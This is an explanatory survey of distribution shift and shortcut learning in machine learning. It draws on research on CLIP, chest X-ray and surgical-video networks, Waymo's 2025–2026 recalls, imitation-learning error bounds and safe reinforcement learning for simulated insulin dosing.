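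The idealised case suggests one reason why the linear relationship between scores in two settings can fail. It assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifier has learned, and that the spread of the data keeps its shape. When Miller and colleagues added plain random noise to photographs, R² was 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of correlations as the photographs. Hospitals differ in how they stain and scan tissue, and if some models rely on the stain while others don't, a change of stain will affect their scores differently.

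Higher accuracy in one setting can also go with lower accuracy in another. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten seeds and for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, some of the resulting classifiers with higher held-out accuracy did worse at the new hospital. The pattern was much clearer when they added classifiers trained with a penalty that pushed them to use different features from one another. Among these, both accuracies rose together up to a point, after which one rose as the other fell.

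Earlier studies had not reported such trade-offs. Teney and colleagues show how one large study could have missed them. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and pooled all ten groups in one plot, the points formed a vertical line that hid the downward slopes. They also found inverse patterns, to some extent, in four of five other datasets. Teams usually keep the version with the best held-out score, but where the slope is negative, this means discarding the network that would have done best in the new setting.

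*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels, together with nuisance features that carry no information about the answer, can also be enough to turn the correlation negative. The paper proves a lower bound on a linear classifier's error under shift. This finding fits the linear task of Puli and colleagues, where the model used noise inputs to memorise the examples that its shortcut got wrong.

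The ranking of robot controllers can change when their camera images change. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) compares controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. On the original tasks, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA beat the paper's own system, DILL. When the images changed, their scores fell by an average of 37.6 and 52.3 percentage points, while DILL's fell by 12.5. OpenVLA-OFT still did better than DILL when only the background or the lighting changed, so the choice between them depends on which changes the robot will encounter.

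### Does scale cure the problem?

The case that scale improves generalisation starts from models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP can sort pictures into classes it was not specifically trained on by comparing each picture with the class names. It does far better on sketches and paintings than networks trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs. But the web has many sketches and paintings, so CLIP probably saw similar images in training, and its better results might not be generalisation.

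Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, first tested whether CLIP generalises well because its training data contains near-copies of the test images. From about 200 million web images they removed the 8.3 million that most resembled a test set of sketches, so that the closest remaining matches were no closer than those in ImageNet. When they trained CLIP from scratch on the rest, its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to reach only about 14% on the sketches, so near-copies explain little of CLIP's advantage.

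However, the training data still contained drawings of other things. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) filtered by style instead, and trained CLIP on 57 million images, almost all photographs. This model scored 17.8% on drawings, paintings and similar pictures. CLIP trained on an equally large random sample of web images scored 39.6% on them, although it was slightly worse on photographs. More than half of the accuracy on drawings thus depended on having such pictures in the training data. The ratio between the two models' scores hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so adding photographs did not close the gap. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with drawings and paintings closed it and barely reduced accuracy on photographs.

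Broad training data helps a safety-critical system, but only in a limited way. A driving network trained on many snowy roads may well handle snow, but because it has trained on snow, its good score there is no evidence of how it will handle dust storms.

The blur and noise in ImageNet-C are common online. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses six distortions that web data are unlikely to contain, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. One large model trained on web images had 99.8% accuracy on undistorted pictures in 16 broad classes. On distorted pictures, its accuracy ranged from 24.6% for stickers to 88.2% for a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Training on the distortions raised these figures to 67.4% and 97.8%, so the distorted pictures still contained enough information for much higher accuracy.

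But people found the distortions hard too. In 11,400 laboratory trials with 19 people, the best of 58 models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, and won by a wide margin on three. This is the strongest evidence here that large models have become better at handling truly unfamiliar images, since people were far ahead only a few years earlier. It's weaker evidence that the models use the right features. Their mistakes overlapped only loosely with people's, and Li and colleagues think it very likely that the models partly use the background, which would help when stickers cover the object and hurt when the background is misleading.

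*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) directly tested the effect of misleading features on 194 public CLIP-like models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). On CelebA, the models classify hair colour in photographs, and gender is the shortcut. On UrbanCars, they classify cars as city or country types, and the shortcuts are the background and a nearby object such as a cow. The study measured worst-group accuracy on both datasets. The last column compares models that differ only in size.

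| Test | Correlation with model size | Correlation with amount of training data | Average effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, overall accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 | +2.6 points |
| CelebA, one shortcut | 0.48 | 0.57 | −0.6 points |
| UrbanCars, two shortcuts | 0.05 | 0.41 | −4.2 points |

Larger models did better in 12 comparisons on UrbanCars and worse in 13, so size didn't reliably help, but the results varied too widely to show that it does harm. Two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars. The lower score is below the 50% expected from random guessing, since there are only two possible answers.

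Training data mattered more. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, against 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. These averages also mix different model designs, so they don't support Sarridis and colleagues' claim that filtering alone explains the gap. Still, among models of the same design, those trained on larger and better-filtered collections tended to do better.

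Further training on misleading cases can make a model worse on ordinary ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports this for two models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, that answer questions about pictures. As the share of misleading cases in the extra training grew, both models got better at handling kinds of misleading features they had not trained on, but worse on ordinary pictures.

### What a held-out score licenses

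A held-out score estimates the average error on new cases from the same distribution. It also limits the error within a subgroup, but only loosely. If the average error is e and a group makes up a share p of the cases, the error within that group can be at most e/p. The pedestrian detector described earlier was wrong on 3.4% of its test frames, and 5% of those frames were taken at night. Given only those two numbers, it could have been wrong on as many as 68% of the night frames. If the test contained no snow, the score sets no limit on the error in snow.

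Engineers can predict more about a network's score in a second setting if they have found a linear relationship between similar networks' scores in the same two settings. This relationship is only an observed regularity, and results on Camelyon17 show that it can fail between hospitals doing the same task. Direct stress tests give more reliable evidence, but D'Amour and colleagues emphasise that the results describe one set of trained weights, not the design or the training method. A manufacturer that retrains its network with a new seed therefore has to repeat the stress tests, even if the held-out score is the same.

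## Evidence from medical imaging and surgery

A chest X-ray contains information about both the patient and the hospital that took it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed how a neural network can use the information about the hospital to look better at diagnosis than it is. They collected 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) research hospital, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, and the labels there also counted cases where the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

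### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Zech and colleagues scored their networks by AUC, which here is the chance that a network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends on which images are in the test, but not on the threshold at which a doctor would act.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai together | NIH only | Mount Sinai only | Indiana |
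|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test, yet within either hospital it did about as well as a network trained there alone. The combined score is higher because many of the patient pairs used to calculate it consist of a patient with pneumonia at Mount Sinai and a patient without it at NIH. A network can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital.

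About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without it came from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ignores the patient, therefore has an AUC of about (0.91 + 0.80)/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray helped, but blacking them out would not have removed the shortcut. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

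To check that the networks used this information, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Each set had 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and 5% of all patients had pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the exact size of the drop there is uncertain, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large to be chance.

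Training a network for a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

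During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams made an extreme version of the same mistake by taking all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks this way, and the networks lost half of their performance at new hospitals. The predictions also shifted strongly when the researchers took a positive and a negative image and swapped the markers that label the patient's left or right side. Better data collection can remove at least some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports telltale differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in a popular COVID-19 collection compiled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals.

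### How large the usual drop is

Researchers chose these cases because something was likely to go wrong, so reviews of many studies are a better guide to the usual size of the drop. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared the performance of 86 published algorithms on data like their training data and on outside data. Of these, 81% did worse on the outside data. The loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at least 0.05 for 49% of the algorithms and at least 0.10 for 24%. None of the study characteristics that Yu and colleagues examined was associated with the size of the loss, which makes it hard to predict which algorithms will lose the most.

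Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022), reports similar results. Across 77 studies, performance fell by 6% on average, but individual results ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss.

A more recent review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), found smaller drops but included only six studies of CT and MRI scans. Four of these reported an AUC for both settings, with drops of 0.01 to 0.04 and a median drop of about 0.03. For example, the AUC of a network that sorted chest scans into COVID-19, influenza and normal fell from 0.91 to 0.90.

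The same review also describes a failure that a single summary number can hide. A network for detecting neck fractures found 85% of them in the original setting and 86% among older trauma patients elsewhere. But its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, so it raised 30 false alarms for every 100 patients without a fracture, instead of 6. The study was small, with 50 fracture patients and 50 others.

The losses in all three reviews come only from algorithms with published tests on outside data. Suleman and colleagues rejected 211 of the 318 abstracts they screened because the work had no such test, so nobody knows whether the typical loss for those algorithms is 0.03 or much more.

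Some commercial products hold up well. *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* (2026), an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a test of RBfracture, a product that looks for broken bones in the limbs. The test included 500 consecutive patients at each of three hospitals in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. RBfracture's sensitivity, the share of fractures it found, was between 80% and 86%, and its specificity was between 93% and 96%. But for wrists, hands and fingers, it found only 75% of fractures at one hospital, compared with 91% and 94% at the other two.

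Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, report networks that were close to useless on data from other sources. They trained seven network designs on each of four public X-ray collections and tested them on all four. Two designs trained on images from a Boston hospital, ResNet101 and DenseNet161, had almost the same AUC on new images from that hospital, 0.872 and 0.879. On images from a Spanish hospital, ResNet101 scored 0.860, but DenseNet161 scored 0.490, slightly worse than random guessing.

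Some of the measured loss may come from the labels rather than from shortcuts. Software had extracted most of the labels from radiologists' written reports, using different methods for different collections, and two radiologists who checked a sample often disagreed with the labels. Rafferty and Rajan also trained each design only once per collection, so some of the difference between the two designs may be due to the random seed.

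### Diagnosis with the lungs removed

A small drop in accuracy at a new hospital is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the network uses the right features, because a shortcut may work at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front. If either is correlated with the disease at both hospitals, a network can use it and still pass an external test.

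Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, took a more direct approach and removed the part of the image that a doctor would want to see. They used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a collection from a Spanish hospital, with labels for five conditions. They prepared the images in five versions:

- the full image
- the image with the lungs blacked out along their outline
- the image with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out
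- only the lungs, cut out along their outline
- only the rectangle around the lungs

They trained separate networks on each version and tested them on all five. They included rectangles because an outline still reveals the shape of the lungs, and because a rectangle also covers structures between the lungs, such as the heart.

For effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93 whenever the training and test images were masked in the same way, even when everything inside the rectangle was hidden. For pneumonia, networks trained and tested with the rectangle hidden reached at least 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-rays scored 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the edges of the images must have contained useful information beyond these three facts.

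The networks trained on full images are more relevant to practice, since nobody would deliberately train a product on X-rays without lungs. For all five conditions, these networks did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. When the lungs were cut out along their outline and shown alone, the networks' AUC was near or below 0.5 for effusion, pneumonia and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung). They did much better when the whole rectangle around the lungs was visible, which suggests that they used something close to the lungs. But when Sourget and colleagues gradually enlarged the blacked-out area, the AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance until the entire image was black.

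Images without lungs still contain some medically relevant information. An enlarged heart is visible if only the lungs are missing, and fluid can show just outside the lung outline. To find out how much a person could diagnose from such images, Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read 75 images, three for each combination of condition and image version. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart.

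This was only one reader, who also found the full images difficult without knowing the direction of the X-rays. A network might also pick up real signs of disease that people can't see. Such signs should be useful on X-rays from other sources, and on those from NIH the networks trained without lungs had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.63. That doesn't rule this out, because networks trained on only the lungs, cut out along their outline, did no better, at 0.53 to 0.60, and those trained on full images reached only 0.56 to 0.72. The masking results are strong evidence that the networks can use information unrelated to the lungs, but weaker evidence about what that information is.

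### The right region but the wrong property

Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, using networks to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors judge how much of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, is taken up by the cup, the hollow in its centre. The network trained and tested on full photographs had an AUC of 0.68. With only the disc visible the AUC was 0.78, and with the disc removed it was 0.58, or 0.44 when a whole rectangle around it was missing. At first these results looked much more reassuring, because they are what one would expect from networks that use the disc and little else.

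However, a network could have learned to associate disc size with glaucoma, even though a large disc is not in itself a sign of the disease. Sourget and colleagues therefore enlarged the masks for one group of photographs at a time, either the healthy eyes or those with glaucoma. At the smallest enlargement they tried, the AUC of the network trained on only the disc jumped to 1.0, meaning that a change unrelated to glaucoma let it separate the two groups perfectly.

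The test is imperfect because a larger mask shows more of the tissue around the disc without making the disc larger. But it shows that the size of the visible area can dominate the output. Disc size differs between populations, so a network that relies on disc size could do worse for groups that were rare in its training data.

The masking experiment did not reveal this because it only tests *where* the useful information is, and the sizes of the disc and the cup are both found in the same place. Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, have the same weakness. Sourget and colleagues used SHAP, a method that covers up parts of an image and measures how the output changes. On a photograph of an eye with glaucoma, SHAP highlighted the disc, as a doctor would hope, but it couldn't show whether the network was using the cup or only the disc's size.

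Heat maps are still useful for finding shortcuts that occupy their own part of the image. On one chest X-ray, SHAP highlighted a pacemaker as a reason for predicting an enlarged heart, although it also highlighted the heart. Heat maps are much less likely to expose a shortcut spread over the whole image, such as the noise pattern of a particular scanner.

Automatic shortcut detectors don't solve the problem yet. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) tested 12 of them on artificial data, where they knew whether a shortcut was present. Three detectors flagged a shortcut in every test that had none. Four others never flagged one, even when the shortcut was strong, partly because they need information about training that the artificial data didn't include.

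### Safe zones that follow the surgeon's tools

In surgery, a shortcut can be the same in every hospital, so even an external test will not expose it. *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Protserov, Repalo and colleagues, 2026) studied a network meant to guide surgeons during keyhole gallbladder removal. The network labels each pixel of the camera image as safe to cut, dangerous to cut or background. The training and test data consisted of 2,627 labelled images from 289 videos recorded at 136 institutions in 37 countries.

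That collection is unusually varied, but only 154 of its images contain no tools. Good surgeons everywhere keep their instruments in the safe zone and point the light at it, so a network can learn to call an area safe because there is a tool in it. It could then mislabel an unsafe area as safe if a less experienced surgeon puts a tool there.

To test for this, Protserov and colleagues looked for 23 short clips in the test videos in which the tools moved but the background hardly did. From each clip they picked 50 pairs of frames with the tools far apart and the rest of the picture nearly unchanged. The correct zones should then be nearly the same in both frames, and so should the network's predictions. They measured the agreement with the Dice score. If a network marks area A as safe in one frame and area B in the other, the score is

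2 × (overlap of A and B) / (size of A + size of B),

which is 1 for identical areas and 0 for areas that don't overlap. They averaged this over the three kinds of zone. This is a matched-pair test, but without correct answers for the frames, so it measures whether the predictions change and not whether they are right.

The ordinary network's consistency averaged 0.873 and fell to 0.668 in its worst clip. In some pairs, the area it marked as safe visibly grew around the instrument. Protserov and colleagues cut out 215 pictures of surgical tools and pasted them into the training images at random positions and angles, so that a tool no longer indicated a safe area. The table compares this method with others.

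| Training method | Average consistency | Worst clip |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.873 | 0.668 |
| Two black tool shapes pasted into each image | 0.879 | 0.652 |
| Losses that control the margins | 0.897 | 0.714 |
| Two real tool pictures pasted into each image | 0.908 | 0.765 |
| Three real tool pictures pasted into each image | 0.897 | 0.780 |

Pasting two real tools into each image raised the average score by about 4 percentage points and the worst score by more than 9. The black shapes covered as much of the image but barely helped, so the gain came from breaking the link between tools and safe zones rather than from hiding parts of the image. The margin-controlling losses, which Puli and colleagues had proposed as a remedy for shortcuts, also helped, but less. Pasting in two tools improved consistency in 19 of the 23 clips. Protserov and colleagues found no clear reason why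 it failed in the other four.

To test the effect of light, the researchers brightened a spot at 50 random positions in each test image and checked how the predictions changed. The effect was largest when the spot lay in the zone the network had marked as safe, where the surgeon would be cutting. In that case, the network changed an average of 5% of the pixels it had originally marked as dangerous to safe. Training with similar bright spots at random positions reduced this to 1.5%. This result may overstate the benefit, since training and testing used the same kind of artificial light. The evidence on tools is stronger in this respect because the test frames came from real operations.

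Neither remedy changed the ordinary test score much, and a network trained with both did about as well as the original on the held-out images, or slightly better. In those images, experienced surgeons' tools and lights were nearly always in the right place, so relying on them didn't lower the original network's score. Protserov and colleagues expect the gain in consistency to matter most for trainees and other surgeons who handle the equipment less predictably, but they haven't yet tested the networks on operations by such surgeons.

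## Evidence from driving and control

Unlike a network that reads X-rays, a network that steers a car affects its own next input, because what the camera sees depends on where the car has just gone. If the network steers slightly too far left, the next frame shows the road from a position that is rare in recordings of good drivers. The network is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car even further from anything in the training data. A controller can therefore cause its own distribution shift, even when the road and weather are the same as in training.

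### How small errors add up

In imitation learning, engineers train a network on recordings of what an expert did in each situation. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on what the network's mistakes can cost over a task of T steps. Let ε be the probability that the network acts differently from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into. Each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible), and J is the expected total cost. Then

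J(network) ≤ J(expert) + εT².

One factor of T arises because the network can make its first mistake at any of T steps. The other arises because a mistake can put it in a situation that the recordings don't cover, where ε doesn't limit its errors, so every remaining step may go wrong.

An error rate of ε = 0.01 means one error on average across 100 separate images. Over a task of T = 100 steps, a controller with the same error rate that never recovers from its first mistake spends an average of about 37 steps in error. The bound, εT², is 0.01 × 100² = 100, which is every step, so at this error rate it rules out nothing. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 steps and the average for a controller that never recovers is about 5. If the task doubles in length to 200 steps, that average rises to about 19, nearly four times as many.

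This is the worst case. A car that drifts within its lane can usually steer back, and if it recovers from each mistake within a few steps, the total grows in proportion to εT instead. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) obtained a bound of that kind for tasks where recovery is quick. In their method, the network drives during training, and an expert supplies the correct action for the situations it gets into.

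A held-out test on recorded driving can't show whether a controller recovers from its mistakes. It measures ε only in the expert's situations, and two controllers with the same ε may perform very differently once their own actions determine the situations they encounter. Engineers have to test recovery by letting the controllers drive, in a simulator or on a road.

### A year of recalls

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities. Between December 2025 and November 2026, it issued recalls for five kinds of situation. The figures for the first three come from Waymo's filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, and those for November come from press reports.

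| Recall | Situation | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | New software |
| May 2026 | Flooded roads with higher speed limits | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive, until a final fix is ready |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software and operational changes |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving, until a final fix is ready |
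| November 2026 | Police hand signals | 4,488 | New software |

Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the school-bus failure to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software also includes features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. After the release, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and had updated every affected car by 17 November.

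Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began reviewing Waymo's remedy on 9 November 2026, and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the update. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March.

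One incident after the update involved a human error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes an empty Waymo in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", so referring the case to a person did not stop the car from driving past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

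NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car reached deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. The software detected water that might be impassable but responded too weakly, slowing the car without stopping it. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This interim remedy narrowed the operating domain but did not change the decision rule.

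The freeway failures came back after a software remedy. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which its cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made changes and lifted the restrictions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo then stopped freeway driving, and by 29 June it had updated the software on all its driverless cars. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight relative to other hazards. Public freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

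Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the recall documents that eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes two incidents behind the ban: three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another car tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, and was still working on a fix at the end of November.

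The other November recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car was following a police officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

### Whether a learned component failed

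Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in all three recall filings. The descriptions elsewhere in the forms only partly explain the cause.

The filing that comes closest to naming a component is the school-bus one, where Waymo blames a new method for predicting other road users' behaviour. Developers often use neural networks for such predictions, but Waymo doesn't say whether this method used one or whether the change involved new training. The wrong decision also depended on an existing feature for not blocking buses, which hadn't caused this behaviour before the prediction method changed. This is a good reason to repeat stress tests on the whole system after an update, not only on the updated part.

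In the flood case, detection worked, so the fault lay in how the system chose its response. That choice could have come from a learned rule, a hand-written rule or a threshold between them. For the May construction events, Waymo says the software failed to recognise the zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. A network that misses cones in an unusual layout would be a clear generalisation failure, but a badly chosen priority could cause a failure in the same place even if every network worked correctly.

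The recalls therefore show that the finished system made wrong decisions in particular scenarios, in some of them repeatedly, but not that a neural network had learned a shortcut.

### A low crash rate alongside repeated failures

Waymo's cars nevertheless crash much less than human drivers. According to Waymo, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, they had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that average human drivers would have had in the same areas. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent.

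These are the company's calculations, but independent work supports them. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* compares about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places and finds 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. For crashes serious enough to report to the police, the reduction was 68% overall, 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the driverless rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small.

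The benefit also varies with the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo counts 15 crashes with injuries, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. For rear-end crashes, it counts 88, compared with 169 for human drivers. The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

This record is compatible with the recalls because a crash rate counts only crashes, and none of the reported closed-lane incidents, or of the school-bus incidents in the first recall, led to a collision. Each incident still removed a protection, leaving the workers behind the cones or the children near the bus to depend on the car's other safeguards or on luck. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, where the construction-zone failures happened.

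Even if such failures did cause crashes, a rare situation could be very dangerous and barely change the average. Suppose that a fleet has 5% of the human crash rate on ordinary miles, but 100 times the human rate in a situation that makes up one mile in 10,000 (these figures are invented). Its overall rate, relative to humans, is

0.9999 × 0.05 + 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.06.

The fleet still has 94% fewer crashes than human drivers. A passenger therefore has good reason to prefer a robotaxi to an average driver, but a road worker who spends every night in that one situation does not.

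A decision rule shared across a fleet can repeat a mistake wherever the same situation recurs. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but seven Waymos went through the cones on the same day. Shared software also makes repairs quicker. The school-bus update reached the whole fleet in 12 days.

### Controllers that passed in training

In a simulator, researchers know which part of the system is learned and can change one condition at a time. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used simulated diabetes patients to test whether a controller that stays within safety limits in training also does so with new patients.

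Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller, or policy, takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm makes actions that lead to more reward more likely. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost for dangerous outcomes and sets a limit d on it. With reward Rₜ and cost Cₜ at step t, and a discount factor γ that gives later steps less weight, the algorithm tries to

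maximise E[Σ γᵗRₜ] while keeping E[Σ γᵗCₜ] ≤ d.

The E stands for an average over outcomes in the training environment, so a policy that meets the limit exactly can still exceed it in a single run or in a different environment.

The controllers in this study recommended insulin doses and meals. Insulin takes hours to act, so a controller that responds to high blood sugar by recommending a second dose too early can cause dangerously low blood sugar later. Kwon and colleagues trained eight algorithms for three types of treatment and three age groups, using one simulated patient for each combination. They then tested the policies on nine other patients per type of diabetes, whose bodies absorbed and responded to insulin differently. The policies could not observe these differences directly.

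The main measure was time in range, the share of time that blood sugar stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The targets were a time in range above 80% and a score below 5 on a risk index that penalises low blood sugar most heavily. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients, with a time in range of 83% to 89%. All seven missed both on the new patients, where their time in range fell to between 74% and 78% and their risk index rose to between 5.7 and 6.6. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, failed even on the training patients, with a time in range of 37%.

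Training on one patient makes this a severe test, and a manufacturer would presumably train on many. Kwon and colleagues chose a single patient to represent settings where data on individual patients are scarce. The result shows that meeting a limit in training is no evidence of meeting it elsewhere, but the size of the drop depends on how narrow the training was.

### Filtering the actions

Kwon and colleagues then added a filter, called a shield, between the policy and the patient. A second network predicts the patient's future blood sugar for each of the policy's most likely recommendations. This network adapts to the patient by reweighting learned patterns to fit recent measurements. If the predicted blood sugar falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high, the shield makes that recommendation much less likely. If blood sugar is already below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks insulin and recommends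 sugar, whatever the prediction.

The table gives the time in range on new patients with the filter, and the change in percentage points from the same policy without it.

| Algorithm | Type 1, pump | Type 2, pump | Type 2, no pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 85.5% (+4.7) | 95.1% (+13.5) | 80.0% (+5.2) |
| PPO-Lag | 85.6% (+8.1) | 93.0% (+14.2) | 81.8% (+4.5) |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.7% (+5.8) | 81.4% (+4.1) | 73.4% (+0.7) |
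| PCPO | 35.1% (−0.1) | 43.6% (+2.0) | 45.1% (+2.9) |

The gains of 13 to 14 points apply only to two strong algorithms and to patients with type 2 diabetes who use a pump. Without a pump, the filter made blood sugar more variable under PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag, even though time in range improved. The filter could do little for PCPO because it only selects from the policy's own candidate actions.

A simpler filter with fixed rules often made blood sugar control worse. It responded to high blood sugar with a large insulin dose, which lowered it too far, and then recommended food, which raised it again. Each correction was reasonable for the current reading, but together they caused wide swings.

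A theorem gives the predictive filter a probabilistic safety guarantee. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the predictor never overestimates blood sugar by more than 10 mg/dL during the period it covers. Then an action that passes the threshold of 80 mg/dL keeps the patient at 70 mg/dL or above with at least that probability. This follows because a true value below 70 with a prediction of at least 80 would mean an overestimate of more than 10 mg/dL.

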